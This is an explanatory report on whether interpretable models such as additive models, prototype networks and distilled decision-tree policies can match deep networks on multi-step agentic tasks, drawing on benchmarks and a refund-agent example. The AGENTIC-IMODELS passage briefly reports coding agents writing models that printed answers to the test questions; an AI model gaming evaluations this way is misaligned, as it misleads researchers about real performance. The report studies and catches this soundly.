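# Can interpretable-by-design models match deep networks on agentic tasks?

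## What it means to match a deep network, and what counts as transparent

In an interpretable-by-design model, the structure a person reads is the structure that computes the output, in whole or in some stated part. A short decision tree is the standard example. A reader starts at the top, answers each yes-or-no question and arrives at the prediction. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of learned numerical weights, often billions of them, and a reader can't follow its computation in the same way. On tables of data, interpretable models often predict about as well as deep networks. It is much less clear whether they can match deep networks on tasks that require a system to act over many steps, use tools and recover from unexpected events. Companies now give such tasks to agents that run on large language models, which are deep networks that learn to predict text.

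An agent that handles refunds for an online shop gets a message from a customer saying that a kettle arrived cracked. Over about thirty steps, the agent reads the message, finds the order, compares the delivery date with the returns rule, asks for a photograph, examines it, looks for earlier claims on the same account, calculates the refund and sends the payment. At step 24, the payment service returns an error, and the agent must check whether the money went through before trying again.

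Suppose the whole agent were a glass-box model, one whose full computation a person can read. For the returns rule, the reader would expect to see two numbers (12 days since delivery and a limit of 30) and the condition that turned them into "continue". For the photograph, which is harder, the reader would want named findings such as "crack in body", a score for each, and some assurance that nothing else in the picture affected the decision. For the payment error, the reader would want the predicted result of an immediate retry (a possible double payment) and the rule that therefore put a status check first. An agent with a deep network inside also leaves a log of messages and tool calls, often with a written rationale. The log records what the agent did, but the rationale may have had little to do with why the agent did it.

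### Agents, policies and trajectories

In this report, an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, a usage common in research on learning from trial and error. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent more narrowly, as a system with a language model as its core reasoning engine, plus perception, memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. That definition describes most current products, but it would exclude a decision tree that steers a vehicle, so adopting it would settle part of this report's question by definition.

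The agent's policy π is the rule that maps its observations o and actions a so far to its next action, so the action at step t is aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The trajectory is the full sequence (o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T) from one run, with T around 30 for the kettle. A task is agentic when success depends on the whole trajectory and the agent must choose later actions based on the results of earlier ones. Small error rates matter more for agents than for classifiers because an agent's mistake can affect the rest of the run. An agent that opens the wrong order at step 2 spends the remaining steps on that order, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the next photograph unchanged.

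### Reading the computation, or explaining it afterwards

Someone who wants to know why the agent paid out can read the computation, if it is readable. Otherwise, they can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of the finished model. The best-known criticism of post-hoc explanations comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

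An explanation is faithful only if it describes the computation that produced the output, so a model that reproduces another model's outputs does not necessarily explain them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the chance of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS never used it.

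Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a case closer to agents, in which Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to describe the first model's state in words, using human players' explanations as the target. The second model learns to imitate those explanations regardless of what the first model computed. Lipton does acknowledge that post-hoc methods do not reduce predictive performance.

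For language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses causal necessity as the test. It counts a design as intrinsic, its term for "by design", if the model computes its output through readable components, so that changing one directly changes the output. In the refund agent, deleting "crack in body" should then change the decision by a predictable amount. The test is useful but lenient, because the paper also counts hybrid designs, in which some information bypasses the readable components through a side channel to preserve performance. A reader of such a model can see that the crack mattered without seeing what else did. The part of a prediction that the named variables do not account for is the residual, and a claim of transparency means little without some idea of its size.

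### Three senses of transparency

Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model "transparent".

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. One of Rudin's examples is a scoring system for re-arrest with five terms, each worth plus or minus one point. The reader subtracts a point if the person was 40 or older at release, adds a point for each risk factor present, and looks up the total in a table, where a score of 2 means a risk of 73.1%. Lipton points out that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path from top to bottom. A balanced tree with ten thousand leaves needs only about fourteen questions per case, so a person can follow any one decision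 without understanding the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a tree node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, even if it has few terms. Even meaningful weights can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

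Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on previously unseen datasets. Deep learning has no comparable guarantee. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts current models under Lipton's three headings, but its criterion for algorithmic transparency is that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. A deep network with published weights would seem to meet that criterion, although people who ask for transparency would hardly consider such a network transparent.

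No type of model guarantees any of these properties. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was writing mainly about single predictions. An agent's policy may be simulatable at every step even though nobody can work out the trajectory in advance, because other parties, such as a customer and a payment service, act between the steps. Zhu and colleagues make a similar criticism of current interpretability methods, most of which were developed for static models.

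### Four senses of "match"

"Match" needs an equally careful definition. The weakest claim is that the readable agent and the network score the same on a benchmark, for example by each completing 50 tasks out of 100. Most published comparisons measure this, but two systems with equal scores can still differ considerably.

It is an open question whether a readable model must reach the network's score with the same training compute (the total arithmetic spent on training), which is a stricter standard than equal score alone. If the readable model needs ten times the compute to reach the same score, the network is ahead at any given budget, and a developer who can afford only one training run will choose the network. This is a live concern, since Gao and colleagues list lower training efficiency among the usual drawbacks of architectures with explicitly readable computations.

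Two agents with the same average score can differ in how reliable they are over repeated runs. If one agent always completes the same half of its tasks and another completes every task half the time, both score 50%. An employer could safely hand the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second has only a 1/64 chance, or about 1.6%, of succeeding in all six of six independent runs of a task. Real agents fall in between. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

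Matching a deep network can also mean matching its breadth. A small policy may handle refunds as well as a network does, but the same network may also translate the complaint, repair the shop's website and draft the reply to a lawyer. Rudin holds that interpretability has to be defined separately for each domain, so her programme addresses breadth less than any other sense of "match".

### Two starting positions

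Rudin's claim is narrower than it is often taken to be. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, and she was writing about high-stakes decisions that affect people and infrastructure. Most of her evidence came from structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from inspecting the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. In a 2018 credit-scoring challenge, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, and a transparent model did as well as the black boxes. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

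The COMPAS result is the best known, but it bears least on deep networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her image example is more relevant. Prototype networks classify a bird by how closely parts of the picture resemble prototypes, which are learned reference cases such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from, but the prototypes sit on top of such a network, called the backbone, which remains as hard to read as before.

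Rudin also offered a general reason to expect readable models to exist. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy on a finite dataset is close to the best. When the data leave much uncertain, this set is large and varied, so it probably contains a simple model. The argument is plausible for predicting re-arrest, where the outcome is noisy and every method reaches roughly the same modest accuracy. It is weaker for tasks where near-perfect performance is possible but requires a lot of knowledge. Many different programs could handle the kettle correctly, but they might all be long.

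The opposing view is that broad skill comes from computation spread over a very large number of units, most of which have no meaning anyone could name, and that reducing the computation to a readable size removes the skill. This view rests on past results; no one in this debate offers a proof. Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and observed that people are not transparent in any of his three senses either. He also gave the example of clinical time series, where linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only with features so heavily engineered that the models were no longer decomposable. The record was worse in language, where Gao and colleagues write that models transparent by construction typically lacked the expressive power for complex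 tasks, though they believe recent designs have begun to close the gap.

Both camps can be right about their own evidence. For agents, the difference between them lies in how much of a task already comes as meaningful variables. The returns window is already such a variable, so Rudin's argument applies to it almost unchanged. The photograph and the customer's rambling message have to be turned into variables before any readable rule can apply.

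### Where the bar stands

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how far deep-network agents have come. METR times human experts on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β ln t)))

The 50% horizon is the task length at which this probability equals one half, which is exp(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β), so an agent whose success falls off slowly with length has a wide gap between the two horizons. A horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human, and METR stresses that it is not the length of time an agent can run by itself. It also doesn't count steps. A clerk might deal with the kettle in twenty minutes, so a task with thirty steps can still be short.

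*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as ones it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

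Time horizons also mislead as a measure of progress for systems that start out behind. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An interpretable agent that made the first gain would have improved less than the ratio suggests.

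METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

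So the bar is high for work that a program can check, and lower, or at least less certain, for other work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks these systems can complete are far shorter than the benchmark implies. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. The refund agent, by contrast, deals with a customer who may be lying, and a wrong payment is hard to recover. A shop would want to know which refunds the agent gets right 99 times in 100. METR does not publish a 99% horizon for any model, because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

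## Glass-box and prototype classifiers and the conditions they depend on

The best evidence that readable models can compete with deep networks comes from classifiers and other one-off predictors. For tables, the usual glass-box choice is the generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the curves' values:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant baseline, and fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the baseline and curves can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p and g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

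When Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s, they used smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees. Every curve starts flat at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree that uses only the first input to predict the model's remaining errors, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It repeats this for each of the other inputs, and cycles through all of them many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the trees for that input add up to one stepped curve, which a computer can store as a lookup table. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) notes that EBMs also use bagging, which means fitting trees to different random samples of the data and averaging them.

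Suppose an online shop fits an EBM to past claims to estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The baseline is −3.0. The claim for the cracked kettle came 12 days after delivery, the customer has made two earlier claims this year, and the kettle cost £35. The reader looks up each value on its curve and finds −0.2 for the days, +0.9 for the earlier claims and −0.4 for the price:

−3.0 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = −2.7

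p = 1 / (1 + e^2.7) ≈ 0.06

If the customer had made five earlier claims, and the curve's value at five were +2.6, the sum would be −1.0 and the probability about 0.27. Nothing else in the calculation would change, so the reader can attribute the whole difference to the three extra claims.

Reading the curves can also expose a dangerous model. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues built to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. Because the model was editable, the team could remove this association before anyone used the model.

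Most current versions add terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which readers view as contour maps and which are harder to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps EBMs learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to compare with domain knowledge, and proposes restricting each one to a single smooth hill. Maps can also show detail that no data support. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found steep slopes in a model of footballers at combinations of height and release clause that no player in the dataset had.

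### Accuracy on tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared EBMs with neural networks and boosted trees. Like EBMs, boosted trees add up many small trees, but each tree can mix inputs freely, so the model doesn't reduce to a set of curves. The team reviewed 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks, and tried 200 random settings for most of its 16 models. The scores below are for tuned models, each combining several settings in an ensemble.

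| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| TabM | neural network | 1,552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| TorchMLP | plain neural network | 1,334 | 10.3% |
| EBM | glass box | 1,292 | 14.4% |

On this Elo scale, a default random forest scores 1,000, and a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The EBM is 277 points behind RealMLP, so it should beat RealMLP on about one dataset in six. The shortfall is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own, averaged over the datasets. If an EBM has an error of 10 units, the best method would typically have an error of about 8.6. The gap is consistent, but many users would accept it for a model they can read. The EBM is close to TorchMLP, so much of the networks' lead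 comes from recent designs.

The best opaque models have very likely moved further ahead since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model, a network that trains on synthetic tables and then predicts on a new table without further training. By the end of October 2026, the model ranked eleventh of 99 methods on the TabArena leaderboard, with an Elo rating of 1,676. The EBM's rating was 1,292, but the difference isn't an exact measure because Elo ratings depend on the pool of competitors.

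On some tabular datasets, EBMs score about as well as neural networks. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an EBM, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 survey respondents, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed published comparisons in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and datasets with more predictors, though this advantage had narrowed over time.

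*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Adding terms for pairs of inputs recovers some of that accuracy. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CoGA²M, an additive model with pair terms, on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification, and versions without pair terms did worse. But CoGA²M includes every pair, so for a table with 20 columns, the reader has to interpret 190 contour maps as well as 20 curves.

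Another result from Dimitriadis and colleagues may matter more for agents than the ranking, because agents often meet situations that their training data lacked. The team used an evolutionary search to cut regions out of the middle of each dataset, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the missing regions. They compared CoGA²M with LightGBM on 22 datasets, using R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. CoGA²M's R² fell by less on 18 of them. The average difference was 0.247, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median is about 0.12. The team had also dropped 13 datasets on which neither model beat a constant guess in the missing regions. Additive structure seems to help when a model can make useful predictions in the missing regions at all, provided the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same.

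### When a simple model exists, and when it doesn't

Ties like the cardiovascular one fit Rudin's argument that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Write L(f) for the error of model f and L* for the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves. The set then contains every f with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept.

The cardiovascular results show that models can be equally accurate overall while disagreeing about individual people. The EBM's score was within 0.001 of TabICL's, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, compared with about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees.

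However, a large Rashomon set may still contain no simple model. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off. Knowing the positions of only two switches doesn't tell you whether the lamp is on, so if all eight combinations are equally common, an additive model fitted in the usual way will predict a probability of 50% for every case, even with pair terms. A decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right. With 20 switches, the tree needs more than a million leaves, but a one-line program that checks whether the number of "on" switches is odd still works. Whether the Rashomon set contains a readable model therefore depends on what form of model the reader wants.

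A user of TabArena's datasets who would accept only a 5% loss couldn't rely on an EBM to stay within that limit, though training may have missed a simple model that would. The Rashomon argument makes it reasonable to look for such a model, but the user still has to find it and measure its performance.

### Prototypes for images

An additive model is no help with a photograph, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a prototype network named ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

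1. An ordinary image network, the backbone, converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents a patch of the picture.
2. The model compares each cell z with each prototype p, a learned list of the same length, by computing the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖². Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total.
3. For each prototype, the model takes the closest cell and converts its distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is now a small constant that keeps the score finite. A distant cell scores near zero and a near-perfect match scores high.
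4. The model multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so people can see it as a real picture. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head prototype scored 6.499 and a wing prototype 4.392. With weights of 1, together they would add 10.891 points to that species' total.

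Chen and colleagues trained each backbone with and without the prototype layer. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each version classified correctly.

| Backbone | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

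The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with the two VGG backbones they raised it. Summing the votes of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, an opaque network, but left the reader with three sets of prototypes to check.

The scores and weights compute the answer, so the explanation is faithful as far as it goes. But ProtoPNet measures similarity as the distance between lists of numbers from an unreadable backbone. Training rewards the backbone for separating species and doesn't require patches with similar numbers to look alike to a person. Chen and colleagues inspected the patches nearest to their prototypes and found that these generally showed the same body part, but they didn't set out to measure how often.

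*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Slightly heavier compression of a woodpecker photograph can change the score for the bird's head, even though the head looks much the same to a person. A reader who sees two similar heads will naturally assume that the resemblance produced the score, when some of it may have come from artefacts they can't see.

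*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a repair that uses a further method to explain the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. This can help the reader, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed to make such explanations unnecessary. Other variants change the comparison instead. Gen-ProtoPNet removes the restriction on prototype size, and NP-ProtoPNet also considers similarity to prototypes of the wrong classes. Both still measure similarity in the backbone's internal space, so the basic problem remains.

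### A glass box as an agent's tool

Agents already use glass-box models as tools. Agents that analyse data rely on statistical software whose charts and tables are meant for people. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex repeatedly rewrite a regression model to make it readable to language models instead. They scored each version on its accuracy across 65 tabular datasets and on how well a language model could answer questions about it from its printed text alone, such as what it would predict for a given input. The second score measures simulatability, with a language model in place of a person.

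One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, ranked nearly as high in accuracy as TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. The language model answered 71% of the questions about HingeEBM correctly, compared with 17% for TabPFN.

The team then gave ten of the evolved models to four agents and tested them on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert analysis. Average scores rose by 72.5% for GitHub's Copilot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.0% for Copilot on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.3% for Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and 7.9% for Codex on GPT-5.3. On a mortgage dataset, for example, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

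As a control, the team used the same prompt to recommend two existing packages of interpretable models. The Copilot agents' scores changed by −2.4% to +3.4%, so recommending a package doesn't by itself explain their gains. Codex improved by nearly 3% in the control, about a third of its total gain. The strongest agent gained least, so today's better agents may benefit less. GPT-4o graded both the BLADE analyses and most of the readability tests during development, so its biases could have influenced both. In some runs the coding agents wrote models that printed the answers to the test questions, and the team detected this with 157 questions it had held back.

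Some of these models are also less transparent than they appear. Eight of the ten have a printed description that the coding agent optimised separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, can print a single slope for an input but use a more precise calculation to produce the output. The printed equation then only summarises the predictor, so it is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a glass box. Even when the model is transparent, the agent remains opaque, because a person can read the regression it consulted but can't see why it chose that regression or how it got from the coefficients to its conclusion.

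### Three conditions that agentic tasks break

The successes on tables and bird photographs share three conditions: the inputs already mean something to a person, the outputs form a small fixed set, and the model makes one decision at a time. The agent's task of handling the kettle refund, taken as a whole, meets none of these conditions.

Its inputs include a price and a delivery date, which an additive model can use directly, and a rambling message and a photograph, which it cannot. ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs depends partly on how they are prepared. The accuracies in the table come from photographs cropped to the bird, using boxes supplied with the dataset. A customer's photograph of a kettle on a cluttered kitchen table would not come with a box. On full photographs, the three ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 4.4 and 5.8 points lower, while B-CNN lost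 only one point.

An agent's outputs are a problem for interpretable models even when the agent only chooses among a few actions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that problems with more than two classes are hard to interpret even for relatively simple additive models. Each class needs its own curve for every input, and the probabilities must add up to one. The curve for "refund" can therefore rise while the probability of a refund falls, if the curve for "pass to a person" rises faster. An agent's output may also be an email or a payment instruction with an amount and an account number, and there are too many possible emails to draw a curve for each. A designer can have the interpretable model choose from a short menu (refund, refuse, ask for a photograph, pass to a person) and leave the wording to a language model, but then only the choice from the menu is interpretable.

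The evidence on tables also depends on decisions not affecting later cases. Erickson and colleagues restricted TabArena to data for which a random split into training and test cases is a fair test, but an agent's actions can change the cases it sees next. The pneumonia model had a similar problem, though it involved only a single decision. Asthma patients had survived because of the care they received, and a hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn some of that care. If a refund agent starts approving all claims under £40 without a photograph, dishonest customers may learn to claim £39, and the price curve fitted to last year's claims will no longer describe them. Steps within a single run depend on each other even more closely. When the payment service returns an error at step 24, the right action depends on whether the agent's own request went through a moment earlier, and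 a table of past claims won't include that unless someone has added a column for it.

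## Decision trees and short formulas as policies

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, in tasks where each action can change what the agent faces next. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over a run.

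"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the state contains everything that matters, a policy needs no memory and can be written as a = π(s). For example, if the refund agent's state includes a "payment received" entry, a rule with one condition handles the payment error at step 24. Without access to that entry, the agent must remember what it did or take an action to check.

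Two more quantities are useful when researchers already have a good policy π*, usually a trained network, which they call the expert. V*(s) is the average reward still to come if the expert acts from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the same average if the first action is a and the expert chooses every action after that.

### Copying a network into a tree

Growing a good decision tree from rewards alone is hard. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older such method on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree averaged 104 points out of 200. Most work on readable policies therefore uses distillation, which trains a network first and then trains a small model to imitate its choices.

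The simplest form is behaviour cloning. The developer runs the expert, records each state with the action the expert took, and fits a tree to the records by ordinary supervised learning. But the records contain only states the expert reaches. An expert that lands a spacecraft well rarely tilts it far, so the records hold few examples of how to recover from a steep tilt. The tree's first mistake may tilt the craft steeply, and the tree must then choose actions in states for which it has little or no data.

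*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this. If the copy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's own states, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the copy's expected extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. This is because the copy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T further steps. For the kettle, with T = 30 and ε = 1%, that is 9 bad steps out of 30, compared with 0.3 if every mistake stayed isolated. This is a worst case, but it does occur in some tasks.

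Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data where the copy actually goes:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Look up what the expert would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the data, fit a new tree to all of it, and return to step 2.

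After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the tree that does best in validation. The third step would be tedious for a human expert, but a network can easily label millions of states. The gap between the tree's performance and the expert's now grows as uTε, where ε is the error on states that the trees themselves reach and u is the most performance that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if one wrong action ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

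VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced, deals with those unforgiving states by giving each state a weight:

w(s) = V*(s) − min_a Q*(s, a)

The weight is the difference in average return between following the expert and taking the worst available action once. Suppose that when the refund agent chooses a greeting, the best choice gives an average return of 10 and the worst gives 9.8. At the payment error, the best choice gives 9 and the worst, a double payment, gives −20. The weights are then 0.2 and 29, so if both states are equally common in the data, VIPER samples the payment error 145 times as often as the greeting when it fits the tree.

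Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that counting a policy's disagreements with the expert isn't enough to judge it. A large prize is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left wins nothing, even though it agrees with the expert everywhere except at the door, while always walking right wins nearly as much as the expert despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

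The weighting also allows a smaller tree, since it can be less accurate in states where the choice of action matters little. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger.

### A policy in three lines

A readable policy can also be a few formulas. In MountainCar, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state is the car's position x and velocity v. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy that computes one score for each action and takes the action with the highest:

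push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, with the car rolling right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.526, −0.076 and 0.600, and the policy pushes the car right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.707, −0.979 and 0.271, and the policy pushes it left.

A reader can also work out the policy's overall strategy from these lines. Subtracting the first score from the third shows that "right" scores higher than "left" whenever 39.067v > 1.732x + 0.521. At x = −0.5 this means v > −0.0088, so the policy pushes right unless the car is already moving left faster than a crawl. It coasts only above v = 0.067, close to the car's top speed. In effect, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

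The nine numbers mean little individually, so a reader has to compare the scores to see the strategy. That takes a few minutes with two inputs and three actions. A policy of the same form for the Atari game Seaquest would contain 3,258 numbers, because the version that Kohler and colleagues used has 180 inputs and 18 actions.

### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies to measure how much performance small models keep. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole and MountainCar, 5,000 for simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games. Instead of pixels, the Atari policies received lists of objects and their positions, which another component had already extracted. The small models were linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (whose nodes can test a weighted sum of inputs) and neural networks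 with at most two layers of 16 units.

The small policies almost always matched the expert on classic control, but on average they didn't on MuJoCo or Atari. DAgger beat behaviour cloning on both classic control and MuJoCo, as the theory predicts, and the Q-weighted version did best on Atari. The small networks tended to score highest on classic control and the trees on Atari, so no type of policy was best everywhere.

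To compare readability without paying human readers, the team measured two versions of simulatability. The time a policy takes to compute one action stands for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. The team first rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time, like the three lines above, because library shortcuts otherwise made policies of very different sizes look equally simple.

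Trees are more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but when measured by size, a network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues take both results as support for their measures, since user studies favour trees and Lipton had argued that a compact network can be more readable than a deep tree. But this is a weak test, because either ranking would have matched the user studies or Lipton's argument. The measures also don't account for whether the inputs mean anything to a reader.

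They then ran the best policy of each type on 100 new episodes. On the spacecraft task LunarLander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best balance of score and readability. On Pong, a tree gave the best balance, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. No policy they tried solved Seaquest. When they predicted readability from features of each task, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of computing time.

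Solving a task is a lower bar than matching a deep network, however. Kohler and colleagues count the simulated runner HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points, and some fairly readable policies reached that score. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports a score of 8,898 for a network trained with the algorithm that Kohler and colleagues used for their MuJoCo experts.

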